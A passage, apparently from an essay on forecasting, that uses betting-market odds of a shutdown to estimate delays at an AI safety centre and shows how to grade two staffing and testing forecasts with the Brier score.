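Betting markets can supply individual inputs. Polymarket's odds of a shutdown are 17.5 per cent, which would add only about a week to the expected delay if the shutdown lasted 43 days, like the one in autumn 2025. A market on whether Congress will pass a full-year Commerce bill by 1 April would be far more useful for the staffing forecast.

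The two forecasts can be graded in January 2028 with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. If the centre has no permanent director and has published no pre-release test, the squared gaps are 0.35² and 0.28², which average 0.10. If it has both, the average is 0.47. Someone who had answered 50 per cent to both questions would score 0.25 either way. Two answers are too few to show whether the method works, but asking the same questions each year about the centre, and adapted versions about the UK institute and the EU's safety unit, would build a record within a few years.
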